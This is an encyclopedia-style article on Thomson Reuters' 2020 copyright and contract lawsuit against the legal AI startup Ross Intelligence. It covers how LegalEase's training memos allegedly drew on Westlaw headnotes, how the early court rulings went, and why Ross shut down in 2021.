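# Thomson Reuters' 2020 lawsuit against Ross Intelligence and Ross's 2021 shutdown

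## Westlaw, Ross Intelligence and the LegalEase contract

*Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* is a US federal lawsuit over the use of copyrighted text to train an AI search engine. Thomson Reuters, the media company that owns the legal research service Westlaw, filed it in Delaware on May 6, 2020, together with its subsidiary West Publishing. Ross Intelligence (ROSS in its own documents) was a San Francisco startup that sold a rival search service to lawyers. Thomson Reuters and West accused Ross of infringing their copyright and of inducing a contractor, LegalEase Solutions, to break its contract with West. In December 2020 Ross announced that it would close its service on January 31, 2021, and blamed the suit. The case continued after the shutdown, and a federal appeals court ruled for Thomson Reuters on the copyright questions in September 2026.

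### What West adds to court opinions

Anyone may copy an American court opinion, because judges and other officials who can speak with the force of law get no copyright in what they write in that role. A private publisher, however, can hold copyright in the notes it adds. Thomson Reuters' *Plaintiffs’ Answering Brief in Opposition to Defendant’s Motion to Dismiss* (2020) cites a Supreme Court decision of the same year, *Georgia v. Public.Resource.Org*, for that distinction, and the company does not claim copyright in the opinions themselves.

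Court opinions are free of copyright but can be hard to obtain. In its counterclaims, ROSS Intelligence (2021) complained that government bodies generally offered no bulk downloads of the law, so a newcomer had to buy a collection. Ross bought its opinions from Casemaker and Fastcase, two publishers much smaller than West.

West has been in this business since 1882. Two of the things its editors add to opinions matter in this case. One is the headnote, a short summary of a single point of law that appears above the opinion on Westlaw. Clicking it takes the reader to the passage it summarises. Under house rules, the editors, all qualified lawyers, keep headnotes under 800 characters where they can and generally follow the court's own wording, but they must also give enough context for a reader who has never seen the opinion.

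Westlaw's headnotes vary in how closely they follow the wording of court opinions. Thomson Reuters illustrated its complaint with two headnotes to *Harper & Row v. Nation Enterprises*, a 1985 Supreme Court case about a magazine that printed passages from a president's unpublished memoirs. Ross pointed out that one was a word-for-word quotation from the opinion. Thomson Reuters replied that the other, which condenses the court's rejection of fair use into one long sentence, had no counterpart in the opinion. A publisher cannot own a headnote that only quotes the opinion. Whether it can own one with no counterpart there, and how many Westlaw headnotes are like that, became a large part of the case.

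West's other addition is the Key Number System, a hierarchy of legal topics under which the editors file headnotes and opinions. Thomson Reuters' *Complaint* (2020) gives the example of the topic "Abandoned and Lost Property", which divides into three Key Numbers: "Nature and elements", "evidence and questions for jury", and "operation and effect". The first divides further into "In general", "Intent", and "Acts and omissions". "In general" is numbered 1k1.1 and held 603 cases in May 2020. A lawyer whose client left a suitcase on a train can look under that number to find what courts across the country have said on the point, whatever words the judges used.

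Westlaw sells access to all this by subscription. Its terms prohibit customers from sharing its content in bulk or using it to build a substitute.

### From student competition to search engine

Ross began in 2014 as a student entry in a competition at the University of Toronto. IBM was looking for applications for Watson, the computer that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!*, and the students proposed using it to answer legal questions. According to the legal technology news site LawNext, their prototype won the university round and came second in IBM's national competition in 2015, as the only entry from outside the United States. The startup incubator Y Combinator then invited the team to join, and they moved to Silicon Valley.

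Accounts of Ross's beginning differ slightly on the date and the founders' backgrounds. Ross admitted Thomson Reuters' allegation that it dated from 2015, but wrote in the same document that it "started in 2014". Most likely, the project began in 2014 and the company in 2015. The appeals judge Montgomery-Reeves (2026), in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, called all three founders computer science students, which seems to be a mistake. Andrew Arruda, the chief executive, was a law graduate of the University of Saskatchewan doing his practical training at a Toronto firm. Jimoh Ovbiagele and Pargles Dall'Oglio were the computer scientists. Ross's filing also describes two computer scientists who teamed up with a lawyer.

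The product let a lawyer type a question in ordinary English instead of a string of keywords. The software then searched about ten million opinions and returned the passages that best answered the question. Unlike later chatbots, which generate new sentences, it showed users only words that a judge had already published. The product originally used IBM's Watson, but Arruda said in an interview, Practice Source's *Exploring the ROSS and Fastcase Partnership*, that Ross had since replaced IBM's technology entirely with its own.

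Ross started with bankruptcy and intellectual property law and eventually covered all practice areas in all 50 states. It meant to compete with Westlaw and advertised against it by name. Ross told the court that it charged under $100 a month, a tiny fraction of Westlaw's rate, but Montgomery-Reeves cites evidence that it advertised prices "in line with" Westlaw's. Some law firms switched from Westlaw to Ross.

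### How LegalEase made the training memos

Machine learning software improves at a task by finding patterns in examples that pair inputs with correct outputs. To train its search engine, Ross needed legal questions matched with passages that answer them, along with passages that do not. A collection of ten million opinions contains the answers, but it doesn't include the questions or labels showing which passage answers which question.

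Ross first asked West for access to Westlaw. West refused because it does not let competitors use its products. As the trial judge, Stephanos Bibas (2023), recounts in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH et al v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*, Ross then turned to LegalEase, a company that did legal research and writing for law firms and other clients. LegalEase brought in a subcontractor, Morae Global. LegalEase had held a Westlaw subscription since 2008, and West did not object because LegalEase sold research work rather than a research product.

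The day after Thomson Reuters sued, Ross's founders wrote in a blog post that the company's work with LegalEase began in 2017. But in its answer to the complaint, Ross admitted working with LegalEase since October 2015. The 2017 date fits the large project at issue in the lawsuit, which the parties called the Bulk Memo Project.

The contract's statement of work, which Ross released and LawNext described, called for 120,000 memos, each with a research question, a reference list and four to six quotations from case law. It did not specify a research database. LegalEase delivered about 25,000 memos, for which Ross paid more than $1 million, or over $40 each.

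To write a memo, a drafter first needed a question. Thousands of times the drafters took one from a Westlaw headnote, which one witness described as an easy way to frame questions. Thomson Reuters would later say that the questions were simply headnotes with a question mark at the end. Ross conceded that the headnotes had influenced the questions but maintained that lawyers had drafted them. (The trial court eventually found infringement for 2,243 headnotes.)

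Next the drafter collected passages from opinions and graded each as great, good, topical or irrelevant. Every memo needed at least one passage of each grade. The great passage was most often the one Westlaw had linked to the headnote, so the drafter could take the question from the headnote and its best answer from the linked passage.

Suppose, for example, that an opinion says a woman who forgot where she had put her ring still owned it because she never meant to give it up. West's editor writes a headnote: "Owner's mere forgetfulness as to location of chattel does not constitute abandonment absent intent to relinquish title." The drafter turns it into a question: "Does an owner's mere forgetfulness as to the location of a chattel constitute abandonment absent intent to relinquish title?" The memo might then contain these passages, which are also invented.

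| Grade | Meaning | Passage from an opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Great | Answers the question completely | "She forgot where she had put the ring, but she never meant to give it up, and it is still hers." |
| Good | Answers most of it | "Property is abandoned only when the owner intends to part with it for good." |
| Topical | Answers some of it | "Courts distinguish lost goods from goods that the owner has thrown away." |
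| Irrelevant | Does not answer it | "The tenant gave notice eleven days late." |

Nobody owns the passages, because judges wrote them. The question is different because it uses the editor's phrases "mere forgetfulness", "chattel" and "relinquish title", none of which the judge in the example used.

Ross then encoded the text of the memos as numbers and processed them further with a program it called a "Featurizer". It used the results to train its search engine to recognize passages likely to answer a legal question. A lawyer could later ask about something in none of the memos, such as an umbrella left in a taxi, and get back a passage from an opinion on forgotten property. The headnotes played a role in training but never appeared on the customer's screen. Both sides accept roughly this description but disagree about its legal significance.

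LegalEase produced the memos partly by hand and partly, for a time, with a bot that scraped text. It also sent Ross a list of 91 topics from Westlaw's Key Number System and a set of 500 opinions with West's headnotes, key numbers and other annotations still attached. Ross admits it "considered" the list in drawing up 38 topics of its own for an experimental classifier that it later abandoned. It says it did nothing with the opinions, and emails it made public at least partly support this. In them, an engineer noticed what looked like Westlaw headnotes in some cases from LegalEase and called them "added noise". Ross's project lead asked for cases without the extra material, and LegalEase agreed. That exchange concerned the annotated opinions, not the memos, where a headnote could appear reworded as a question and without a label.

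The evidence is mixed on how much Ross knew about its contractor's methods. LawNext's *ROSS Makes Next Move in Court* (2020) reports that in December 2020 Ross told the court it had asked only for quotations from raw opinions, had instructed LegalEase not to breach any contract with a third party, and had neither known nor chosen which research service LegalEase would use. After reviewing both sides' evidence, Bibas thought Thomson Reuters had strong evidence that Ross did know LegalEase was using Westlaw. He added that this was unsurprising in a legal research project and did not prove that Ross knew of any infringement. Ross also had evidence that it never specifically told LegalEase to use Westlaw.

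### West's suit against LegalEase

West noticed the project because LegalEase's use of Westlaw rose steeply in 2017. It wrote to LegalEase on January 4, 2018 to terminate the subscription, effective January 17, and sued LegalEase in federal court in Minnesota that year.

The Minnesota case was about the subscription contract. West brought no copyright claim there, and Ross was not a party, but West obtained thousands of documents and hours of testimony from Ross, which Ross said cost it $100,000. LegalEase also brought claims against West, since the caption of the District of Minnesota's *Consent Judgment and Stipulated Permanent Injunction* (2020) lists it as a counterclaim-plaintiff. The judgment does not describe those claims, and it dismissed them along with everything else in the case, so the court never ruled on their merits.

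Lawyers for both companies signed the judgment on May 4, 2020, and Judge David Doty entered it on May 5. It rests on a private settlement, and it mentions no payment beyond a clause that leaves each side to bear its own legal fees. The core of it is a permanent injunction, which forbids LegalEase to:

- store, reproduce, distribute or otherwise use Westlaw content, including the headnotes and the Key Number System;
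- share Westlaw login details with unauthorised people;
- create or use a bot to copy, store or distribute Westlaw content in bulk;
- reproduce or distribute that content in bulk to third parties at a third party's direction;
- infringe West's intellectual property in Westlaw, directly or indirectly.

The fourth item seems to describe the Ross project as West saw it. But the parties agreed to the order, and Judge Doty did not find that LegalEase had done any of these things. The judgment also did not bind Ross.

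West sued Ross the next day. Ross always put the gap between the suits at one day, counting from the judge's order, while Bob Ambrogi (2020), the journalist behind LawNext, counted two days from the signatures. Ross also complained that West had gone ahead in Delaware without getting relief from a protective order in Minnesota, which restricted what West could do with the documents it collected there. The consent judgment let West keep copies of those documents despite the protective order, but it did not mention using them in another lawsuit. Thomson Reuters answered that West had returned Ross's documents at Ross's request. ROSS Intelligence (2020) replied that West returned them months after the Delaware filing, when it had already learned what was in them.

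## What the complaint alleged and how Ross answered

In a 17-page complaint filed on May 6, 2020, Thomson Reuters and West alleged that Ross had asked for access to Westlaw, that West had refused, and that Ross had then paid LegalEase to copy the content and hand it over "en masse" so that Ross could "rush out a competing product". They based two legal claims on these allegations, which they did not have to prove at this stage.

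### Count I: copyright infringement

A copyright plaintiff has to show that it owns a valid copyright and that the defendant copied original parts of the work. To support the first point, Thomson Reuters attached its registrations. It registers Westlaw with the US Copyright Office every three months. The certificates went back to 1981 and, according to LawNext, ran to more than 300 pages.

The second was harder, because LegalEase had used Westlaw and Ross had the product. Thomson Reuters therefore pleaded infringement in three forms.

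Thomson Reuters alleged direct infringement, which means that Ross did the copying itself. It alleged that Ross reproduced the material LegalEase sent and used it to make a derivative work, which is a new work based on an existing one.

Contributory infringement means knowingly causing or helping someone else to infringe. Thomson Reuters alleged that Ross hired LegalEase to get Westlaw content, and that Ross knew LegalEase was infringing because Ross received tens of thousands of documents containing that content "or materials based thereon".

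Vicarious infringement means profiting from someone else's infringement while having the power to control it. Thomson Reuters alleged that Ross profited through cheaper development, content it did not pay for, and investment it would not otherwise have attracted. It also alleged that LegalEase was Ross's agent and that Ross controlled how LegalEase made and delivered the documents.

Under the two indirect forms of infringement, Ross could be liable for what LegalEase's drafters did with the headnotes even if nobody at Ross ever handled one.

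### Count II: tortious interference with contract

The second claim concerned LegalEase's subscription. In a later brief, Thomson Reuters listed the five things a plaintiff must show under Minnesota law, which it thought applied: a contract existed, the defendant knew of it, the defendant intentionally caused a breach, the defendant had no justification, and the breach caused damage. Ross accepted that the complaint covered the contract and the damage but disputed the other three.

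According to the complaint, LegalEase's contract with West included these terms:

- A subscriber may not sell, store or transfer Westlaw data in bulk, or in any way that could replace Westlaw.
- It may not use the data as a component of material it offers for sale.
- It may keep "insubstantial portions" for an active matter, if they have no independent value outside its own work product.
- It may occasionally send single documents to third parties in connection with actual matters.
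- It may not run or install software on West's products or network.

These terms cover more than copyright does, because they apply to "any data" in West's products, including the court opinions. If LegalEase passed on opinions in bulk, it could have broken its contract without infringing copyright.

The complaint was weakest on Ross's knowledge of the contract. Thomson Reuters did not allege that anyone at Ross had read it. Instead, it inferred that knowledge from the fact that West had turned Ross away, Westlaw was behind a paywall, and Ross then hired a company that had a password.

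### What West saw and what it inferred

West's best evidence came from monitoring how subscribers use Westlaw. Until July 2017, LegalEase averaged about 6,000 transactions a month, counting every search and every document viewed, printed, downloaded or emailed. The figure then climbed to about 236,000, almost five times the average for the AmLaw 100, a group of the largest American law firms.

Thomson Reuters alleged much of the rest "upon information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims the plaintiff believes but does not know first-hand.

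| Subject | What West stated as fact | What it pleaded "upon information and belief" |
|---|---|---|
| Usage | LegalEase's transactions rose from about 6,000 to about 236,000 a month | LegalEase was copying content at Ross's direction |
| Bot | Activity under some LegalEase logins looked automated, with content apparently downloading in bulk | LegalEase had set up the software for Ross's benefit |
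| Key Number System | The software was working through it systematically | The purpose was to reproduce and store its organisation |
| Interview of July 2017 | LegalEase said it was feeding "a machine learning legal research firm" with "tons and tons of legal research" | That research was copyrighted Westlaw content |
| Ross | West had refused it access to Westlaw | Ross copied what LegalEase sent and used it to create its platform |

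So West could see heavy and apparently automated use on LegalEase's side, but not what went to Ross or what Ross did with it. The usage figures do not show that either. LegalEase's 25,000 or so memos, at four to six passages each, needed at least 100,000 passages from opinions, and finding those would have raised the figures even if no drafter had looked at a headnote.

The complaint also did not explain how Ross had allegedly "used" Westlaw content to build its platform. It mentioned machine learning only when quoting LegalEase's interview. It left out the questions and graded answers, and how a headnote could help train a search engine. Thomson Reuters wrote instead that Ross needed legal content, descriptions of it and a way to organise it, which sounds more like copying a library than training a model. It also asserted that Ross's algorithms worked in a way "analogous" to Westlaw's, without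 explaining the resemblance. The phrase "materials based thereon" was probably its closest reference to the training memos, since "tens of thousands of documents" roughly fits their number.

### What Thomson Reuters asked for

Thomson Reuters named no sum, but the list of requests was long. It wanted the court to:

- forbid Ross, first provisionally and then permanently, to infringe, "including, but not limited to, offering ROSS's legal research product";
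- order Ross to remove Westlaw content from the product and destroy it;
- make Ross account for its profits and for the value of the business opportunities it had gained;
- award damages, including statutory damages for wilful infringement, which a court can set without proof of the actual loss;
- award punitive damages for the interference with LegalEase's contract;
- make Ross pay legal fees, costs and interest.

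The request for an injunction was the most dangerous to Ross because the company had one main product. None of the requests had any force until a judge granted it, but potential investors could read them.

### Ross's denials of May 7, 2020

Ross replied the next day with a press release and a blog post. "We never asked for or used proprietary data from Westlaw," Arruda said in the release (ROSS Intelligence, 2020). He told the trade site Artificial Lawyer that the company's posts contained "irrefutable proof" (*ROSS Fires Back At Thomson Reuters Over Data Case*).

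Part of Ross's answer was strong, because it could point to its suppliers if the accusation was that it had taken its collection of opinions from Westlaw. In a statement that Artificial Lawyer reprinted, the founders said the company's database of primary law had cost over a million dollars.

The founders also argued that headnotes would have been useless to them. They wrote that Ross could not match Westlaw's editorial material to the opinions in its own database, that its software extracted answers from opinions instead of composing them, and that anybody could visit the site and see that it carried no editorial content. These points concern what customers saw. They do not rule out the use of headnotes in training, because the founders wrote in the same statement that Ross "needed legal questions mapped directly to passages from case law", and headnotes with their linked passages came close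 to that.

The statement of work supported Ross's claim that it never ordered Westlaw material, but it too did not specify where 120,000 legal questions were to come from.

The "added noise" emails were not about the memos either. In the lines LawNext quoted, both the engineer and the project lead referred to "cases", which fits the annotated opinions. An engineer looking for stray Westlaw text would have had little reason to look closely at the question in a memo.

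The founders also overstated what the emails show. They wrote that Ross had "immediately told" LegalEase not to include "such proprietary information", but nobody at Ross mentions ownership in the quoted lines. The engineer's objection was technical, and the project lead asked for cases "without that extra info". (The press release has "Westlaw" in brackets before "info".) The emails are decent evidence that Ross did not want annotated opinions, but also that two people at Ross had reason to think LegalEase was working in Westlaw, which did not help Ross on the question of what it knew.

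In 2025 the federal district court in Delaware wrote that the copyright dispute "boils down to" whether the memo questions copied the headnotes or came from the opinions. The evidence Ross published in May 2020 did not address that, but the complaint had not framed the dispute that way either.

Arruda's last argument was that West had already examined Ross's documents. During the LegalEase case, West had subpoenaed Ross's communications, agreements and work product, and by his account it found no evidence that Ross had asked LegalEase to use Westlaw or benefited from Westlaw's data. West had thousands of Ross's documents but still pleaded the copying "upon information and belief". This may be because the documents held nothing useful, or because of the Minnesota protective order.

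### The motion to dismiss

Ross's first formal response was a motion to dismiss, which Law360 reported was filed on July 13, 2020. In such a motion, the defendant argues that the facts alleged in the complaint would not amount to a valid claim even if they were all true.

Much of Ross's motion disputed whether anyone could own the headnotes and the Key Number System. In the passages quoted in LawNext's *ROSS Asks Court to Dismiss Thomson Reuters Lawsuit* (2020), Ross called headnotes "recitations of rules and concepts copied from judicial opinions" and compared them to public boundaries on a map, which no mapmaker can own. It described the Key Number System as an alphabetical list of topics with numbers added in order. Thomson Reuters answered that the subtopics are not alphabetical and that somebody had to choose the topics. It wrote that a first-year law student might expect one big heading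 called "Property", but West had made "Abandoned and Lost Property" a separate topic. Thomson Reuters also cited a 1997 appeals court decision that protected a dental association's code of procedures because "classification is a creative endeavor".

Ross repeated that it had no use for such material, because headnotes and key numbers depend on continuous human labour and relying on them would have been "antithetical to ROSS's technical strategy". It also told the court that it trained its system "solely based on public legal text". The passages in the memos were public legal text, but the questions cannot have been, whether the drafters invented them or adapted them from headnotes.

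Ross's better argument was that the complaint lacked details showing that anybody had copied the headnotes. Ross wrote in its August 20 reply brief that lawyers use Westlaw every day without touching the headnotes, so heavy use by LegalEase did not show copying. Neither access to a work nor selling a rival product is copying. Thomson Reuters said Ross had the missing details, since nobody can tell from using a search engine what went into building it. Courts allow pleading "upon information and belief" when the other side controls the facts. Ross replied that West had already had access to its documents and witnesses in the LegalEase case.

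Thomson Reuters also held Ross's silence against it, writing that Ross never denied in its brief that it had hired LegalEase to get Westlaw content. Ross answered, correctly, that it was not yet time to deny allegations.

On the interference claim, the two sides mostly argued about whether West had sued in time. West ended LegalEase's subscription in January 2018 and sued Ross in May 2020, two years and four months later. The time limit for such a claim is two years in California, where Ross had its offices, and six in Minnesota, where West is based. A Delaware court applies the shorter of its own three-year limit and the limit of the state where the claim arose. If the claim arose in Minnesota, West had three years and sued in time. If it arose in California, West was about four months late, unless the two years began only when it discovered Ross's part in the breach.

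### Judge Stark's questions

Leonard Stark, then chief judge of the federal trial court in Delaware, heard the motion by video in November 2020. According to LawNext, he asked Dale Cendali, the lawyer for Thomson Reuters, why he should not take her to be saying "we're just completely speculating here" about whether Ross had used protected material. Cendali called it a "plausible inference" that Ross had, because West had refused Ross access, Ross had hired LegalEase, and LegalEase had delivered content in bulk. "I mean why would they go through all this if they didn't use it?" she asked.

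Stark was also unhappy with the term "Westlaw Content", which he read as including opinions and statutes that nobody can own. When he asked whether the claim extended to Westlaw's search algorithms, Cendali said "Definitely". He asked how Ross could have known that from the complaint, and she offered to amend it. When he asked how soon she could say exactly what was protectable, she replied that Ross knew "better than we do as to what they copied".

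Stark also pressed Ross's lawyer, Gabriel Ramsey. He pointed out that Thomson Reuters held 161 registrations for Westlaw and asked whether these created a presumption that something in it was protectable. Ramsey conceded that they generally would. Stark then asked whether it could be infringement if Ross had copied headnotes or key numbers while creating its system, but none of them appeared in its search results. Ramsey said that if Thomson Reuters could directly establish this, "that may state a claim". He maintained that the complaint contained no such allegation, nor any fact suggesting that headnotes "somehow drove algorithm development".

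That concession greatly weakened the argument that Ross must be innocent because its website showed no headnotes, though this may not have been clear at the time.

To address the vagueness, Stark said that if the case survived, the plaintiffs would have to serve "something like infringement contentions" fairly early, according to a transcript excerpt in IPDE (2021), a blog about intellectual property cases in Delaware. Infringement contentions, familiar from patent cases, are formal lists of what the plaintiff owns and what the defendant allegedly copied. The blog reviewed other recent Delaware copyright cases and found no such requirement.

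While the motion was pending, Ross answered only the interference claim. In its amended answer of January 25, 2021, Ross admitted that West had denied it direct access to Westlaw, that it had hired LegalEase, and that LegalEase had sent it excerpts from opinions. It denied inducing any breach. Among other defences, Ross argued that it had relied in good faith on what LegalEase had told it, and that West was seeking double recovery because it had already sued LegalEase over the same breach and obtained a judgment.

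### The ruling of March 29, 2021

Stark denied the motion, allowing both claims to proceed. On copyright, LawNext reported, he held that Thomson Reuters had identified the work, its ownership, its registrations and the acts of infringement. The registration certificates were enough at this stage because they count as initial evidence that a copyright is valid. He called Ross's objections to copyright in the material "important and interesting questions" for a later stage. He also rejected the idea that Thomson Reuters should have reverse-engineered Ross's platform before suing. On the interference claim, he found the elements adequately pleaded. He could not yet choose between the time limits because he could not tell where the injury had occurred.

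Stark had asked at the hearing whether the plaintiffs were "completely speculating", but his ruling does not necessarily mean he had changed his mind. Judges use hearings to press each side on its weakest point. In the ruling, he had to take the alleged facts as true, draw every reasonable inference in the plaintiffs' favour, and decide whether the claim was plausible, even if it was not probable. He could think it quite possible that LegalEase had only searched for opinions and still find that a forty-fold jump in usage, after Ross hired the company, made copying a reasonable inference. Choosing between the two explanations required evidence, which parties gather in discovery, the next stage.

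The ruling therefore established very little about what Ross had done. Stark described the claim he allowed to proceed as "mass, illicit downloading" of Westlaw material that Ross then used to develop its platform, a description about as general as the complaint. Eight weeks after Ross closed its search service, Arruda told LawNext that "the court's decision changes nothing" and that Ross looked forward to proving its case.

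## Why Ross closed in January 2021

Ross announced its closure on December 11, 2020, while Judge Stark was still considering the motion to dismiss. It had stopped accepting new customers four days earlier. ROSS Intelligence's *Announcement* (2020) said the service would run unchanged until January 31, 2021. Customers could export their data from the start of January, and Ross would help them move to Fastcase, vLex or Casetext, three other legal research services. Fastcase's chief executive, Ed Walters, promised to honour the contracts of Ross's subscribers at no charge, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Legal AI Pioneer ROSS to Close, Marking End of Era* (2020).

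Ross planned to lay off its staff but keep the company in existence to fight the case. The founders wrote that they would pursue their vision "in the courthouse rather than the marketplace".

Arruda described the closure as a pause. He told LawNext that Ross hoped "to return to business as usual" after the litigation, perhaps by licensing its technology or developing the existing platform. Legal Futures' *AI pioneer closes in face of Thomson Reuters claim* quotes him on Twitter: "The plan is to win the litigation, then build the team back up." Ross did not resume business. By March 2021 Arruda was running a medical software company, according to LawSites' *Former ROSS CEO Leaps from Law to Medicine with New Startup* (2021). Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight*, published after the 2026 appeal, calls Ross "defunct".

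Thomson Reuters did not respond to Ross's account of the closure, with a spokesperson saying only that the company does not comment on litigation, according to ABA Journal's *ROSS Intelligence will shut down amid lawsuit from Thomson Reuters*. Most of what is known about the reasons therefore comes from Ross and its backers.

### Legal bills and lost investment

The founders said they closed Ross because "litigation is expensive" and they had been "unable to raise another round of funding". But they also said Ross had insurance for its litigation costs. If the insurer was paying the lawyers, legal bills cannot have used up Ross's money. The company was spending money on its ordinary operations and had no new investment to replace it. The main harm it blamed on the suit was therefore lost investment.

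Later events fit this reading. Ross kept litigating for more than five years after it ran out of money to operate. When the trial judge, Bibas, ruled on its antitrust counterclaims in September 2024, his opinion listed fifteen lawyers from two firms as Ross's counsel. Ross had no customers by then, so the insurer presumably paid its legal fees.

The founders did not name the insurer, though, or give the policy's limit, deductible or starting date. If the cover began late or carried a large deductible, Ross may have paid for the first months of the case itself. In January 2021, ROSS Intelligence's *Amended Partial Answer and Defenses and Amended Counterclaims* (2021) listed the cost of defending itself among the company's losses. This suggests that Ross did not have full cover from the first day, although lawyers tend to plead every loss they can think of.

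Ross said that before Thomson Reuters sued it, it had paid over $100,000 in legal costs to answer West's subpoena in the LegalEase case. The founders called this "a financial blow" in their May 2020 statement in Artificial Lawyer. The expense hurt Ross, but it was under 1% of the roughly $13 million the company had raised from investors, so it cannot explain the closure.

In the same statement, the founders predicted the larger problem, writing that by suing, Westlaw was "interfering with our chances of securing more funding or merging with other companies". They wrote this the day after the complaint and seven months before the closure, so they did not invent the explanation afterwards. But they also wrote that Ross needed more funding or a merger to compete, so it was already counting on one or the other before the suit.

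### Why a pending lawsuit deters investors and buyers

The lawsuit threatened the future value that a venture investor in Ross would be buying. If Thomson Reuters won the injunction it sought against Ross's main product, the investor could own part of a company with nothing to sell. Ross would also have to pay any damages before shareholders received anything, so an investor's money might go to Thomson Reuters. The founders said their insurance covered litigation costs but did not say whether it covered damages.

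Risk alone should only make investment more expensive for Ross. Suppose the company would be worth $20 million without the suit, and an investor sees a one-in-four chance that a court will make it worthless. Its average value is then $15 million, and the investor can ask for a larger share for the same money.

An investor in 2020 had little basis for putting the chance at one in four rather than one in ten or two in three. It depended on how LegalEase had written 25,000 memos, and Ross knew more about that than any outsider. An investor who suspects the founders know something worse will ask for a very large discount or decline to invest.

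Money invested in the summer of 2020 would also probably have run out before the case ended. Stark did not rule on the motion to dismiss until March 2021, and the appeals court did not decide the copyright questions until September 2026. Ross would probably have needed more money from other investors, who would have faced the same uncertainty, so one investor willing to take the risk might not have been enough.

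Potential buyers faced a similar problem, because a company that bought all of Ross would also have taken on the lawsuit. Buying only the software might have avoided some of the liability, but Thomson Reuters' main complaint was about how Ross had built that software.

Both strong and weak suits can have these effects, so Ross's closure is not evidence that Thomson Reuters had a bad case. Nor is it evidence for the founders' claim that Thomson Reuters "devised" the suit as a burden.

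Although Ross blamed the lawsuit for its closure, it then tried to keep the case going. Some observers expected Thomson Reuters to drop the case once Ross announced its closure. In federal court, a plaintiff can usually do that without the judge's permission until the defendant files an answer, and can sue again later. According to the Canadian technology news site BetaKit, Ross withdrew part of its motion to dismiss and filed counterclaims to prevent such a dismissal. Arruda tweeted on December 14 that a voluntary dismissal "would have been devastating to ROSS and the legal research industry". He had some reason to think so, because investors would still have had cause to worry if Thomson Reuters could sue again, and Ross would have had no ruling to show them.

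### Funding before and after the suit

Ross's last investment of known size was an $8.7 million Series A in October 2017. A Series A is usually a startup's first large round after its seed money. iNovia Capital led the round, and the other investors included Y Combinator and the venture arm of the law firm Dentons. LawNext puts the earlier seed money at $4.3 million. The British legal magazine Law Gazette gives a total of $13.1 million over seven rounds, slightly more than those two sums combined.

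Ross did raise money after 2017. *'We're still writing our legacy'* (Subramaniam, 2021), an article for the Canadian news site The Logic, cites data from the startup investment database PitchBook that dates Ross's final round to May 31, 2019. The size of that round is undisclosed. Artificial Lawyer found three separate Series A rounds on Crunchbase, a similar database, in 2017, 2018 and 2019. It took this as a sign that Ross was developing more slowly than a startup should, since a growing company would normally move on to a larger Series B.

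The timing only partly supports Ross's account. Investors were still funding Ross eleven months before Thomson Reuters sued, even though West was already suing LegalEase. There is no record of further investment after May 2020. But by then Ross's 2017 funding was two and a half years old, and the company had spent more than $2 million on the training memos and its database, so it would soon have needed more money even without the suit. Thomson Reuters also sued during the first spring of the pandemic, when many investors were cautious.

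The most direct evidence that the suit drove investors away comes from one of Ross's investors, who told Subramaniam anonymously that "in this specific case, yes, it scared investors away". This person was in a position to know, but also had a reason to blame Thomson Reuters. No public account names an investor who turned Ross down or gives the date of a failed negotiation.

There is even less evidence about merger talks. LawNext reported that the suit had crippled Ross's ability to explore an acquisition, but named no possible buyer. In his 2024 opinion, Bibas mentions testimony about buying Ross as a company, but gives no date or buyer and sets the testimony aside as irrelevant to the antitrust question before him. He also left a motion about damages undecided because he had already rejected the antitrust claims on other grounds, so he did not examine Ross's losses in that opinion.

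### Customers who stayed with Westlaw

Ross's own pleading of January 2021 is the best evidence that the company had problems besides the lawsuit. Ross wrote that lawyers liked its search engine but then asked which collection of law it searched, and "this proved to be a serious problem". They worried about missing an old case, an unpublished opinion, or a new decision that Ross had not yet added. Ross invested heavily in a partnership with Fastcase to fill the gaps, but "customers were still not convinced". Both solo practitioners and large firms raised this objection. They subscribed to Westlaw for its collection and saw no point in paying for a second search tool.

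Figures in the same document suggest that law firms had little room in their budgets for a second research subscription. Ross wrote that the share of firms using only one research service had risen from around 10% in 2008 to over 50% in 2020. Firms had once passed on over 80% of their research costs to clients but now recovered less than 30%. In a 2020 survey, 83% of responding firms had Westlaw, and only 1% said they were extremely likely to drop it. Firms cutting back to one service would mostly keep Westlaw, whether or not Thomson Reuters sued Ross.

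Ross had a reason to stress all this, because its antitrust counterclaims accused Thomson Reuters of shutting out rivals by selling the Westlaw collection only together with Westlaw's search tools. Ross's case was stronger the more customers depended on the collection. Elsewhere in the pleading, Ross wrote that it had begun to build "an enthusiastic user base in 2019" before Westlaw "pounced". Ross blamed Westlaw for both problems, but the first would have existed without the lawsuit.

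Thomson Reuters had the opposite incentive, because harm to the market for the original work counts against fair use. Thomson Reuters (2025) argued on appeal that Ross had created a substitute for Westlaw. Neither side's description of Ross's business is neutral.

Independent evidence about Ross's customers is sparse. The founders said in May 2020 that they had "signed up thousands of lawyers and law firms". It is unclear how many were paying, since Ross offered a 14-day free trial with no credit card required. Sponsored content in Above the Law (2019) named Latham & Watkins, Dentons, Baker Hostetler and Jackson Lewis among the early adopters, and Law Gazette lists Dentons and Seyfarth Shaw as users. Dentons was also an investor. Artificial Lawyer could not tell how many large firms still used Ross by the end of 2020.

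Ross also claimed that some customers wanted its search engine combined with Westlaw's collection. Bibas found little support for this in the testimony of Ross's employees. Asked who had wanted to buy the search tool separately, one former employee answered, "There were customers that would come into the chat." The only prospective customer any of them named was the US Department of Justice.

Ross's revenue is not public. The business directory Owler estimates it at between $100,000 and $5 million a year, a range too wide to be useful.

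### Whether Ross was cheap

Westlaw had no single price, so Ross's claim to charge under $100 a month, "a tiny fraction" of Westlaw's price, may not conflict with the "in line with" advertising that Montgomery-Reeves cited. The figures below come from the sponsored piece in Above the Law, Ross's pleading, Ross's blog post *The Death of Westlaw Contracts and Pricing*, and LawSites' *Price Wars in Legal Research Mean Deals for Small Firms* (2019).

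| Service | Monthly price | Terms | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ross, May 2019 | $125 | No minimum term | Above the Law |
| Ross, probably later | $89 | Case law from all US jurisdictions, monthly commitment | ROSS Intelligence |
| Westlaw "Essentials" for a two-lawyer firm | $100 | New York law only, three years | ROSS Intelligence |
| Westlaw for a solo practitioner | $396 | Three years, rising 5% a year | ROSS Intelligence |
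| LexisNexis for one or two lawyers, 2019 | From $75 | Flat rate | LawSites |
| Casetext for small firms, 2019 | From $65 | First lawyer; $55 for each of the others | LawSites |

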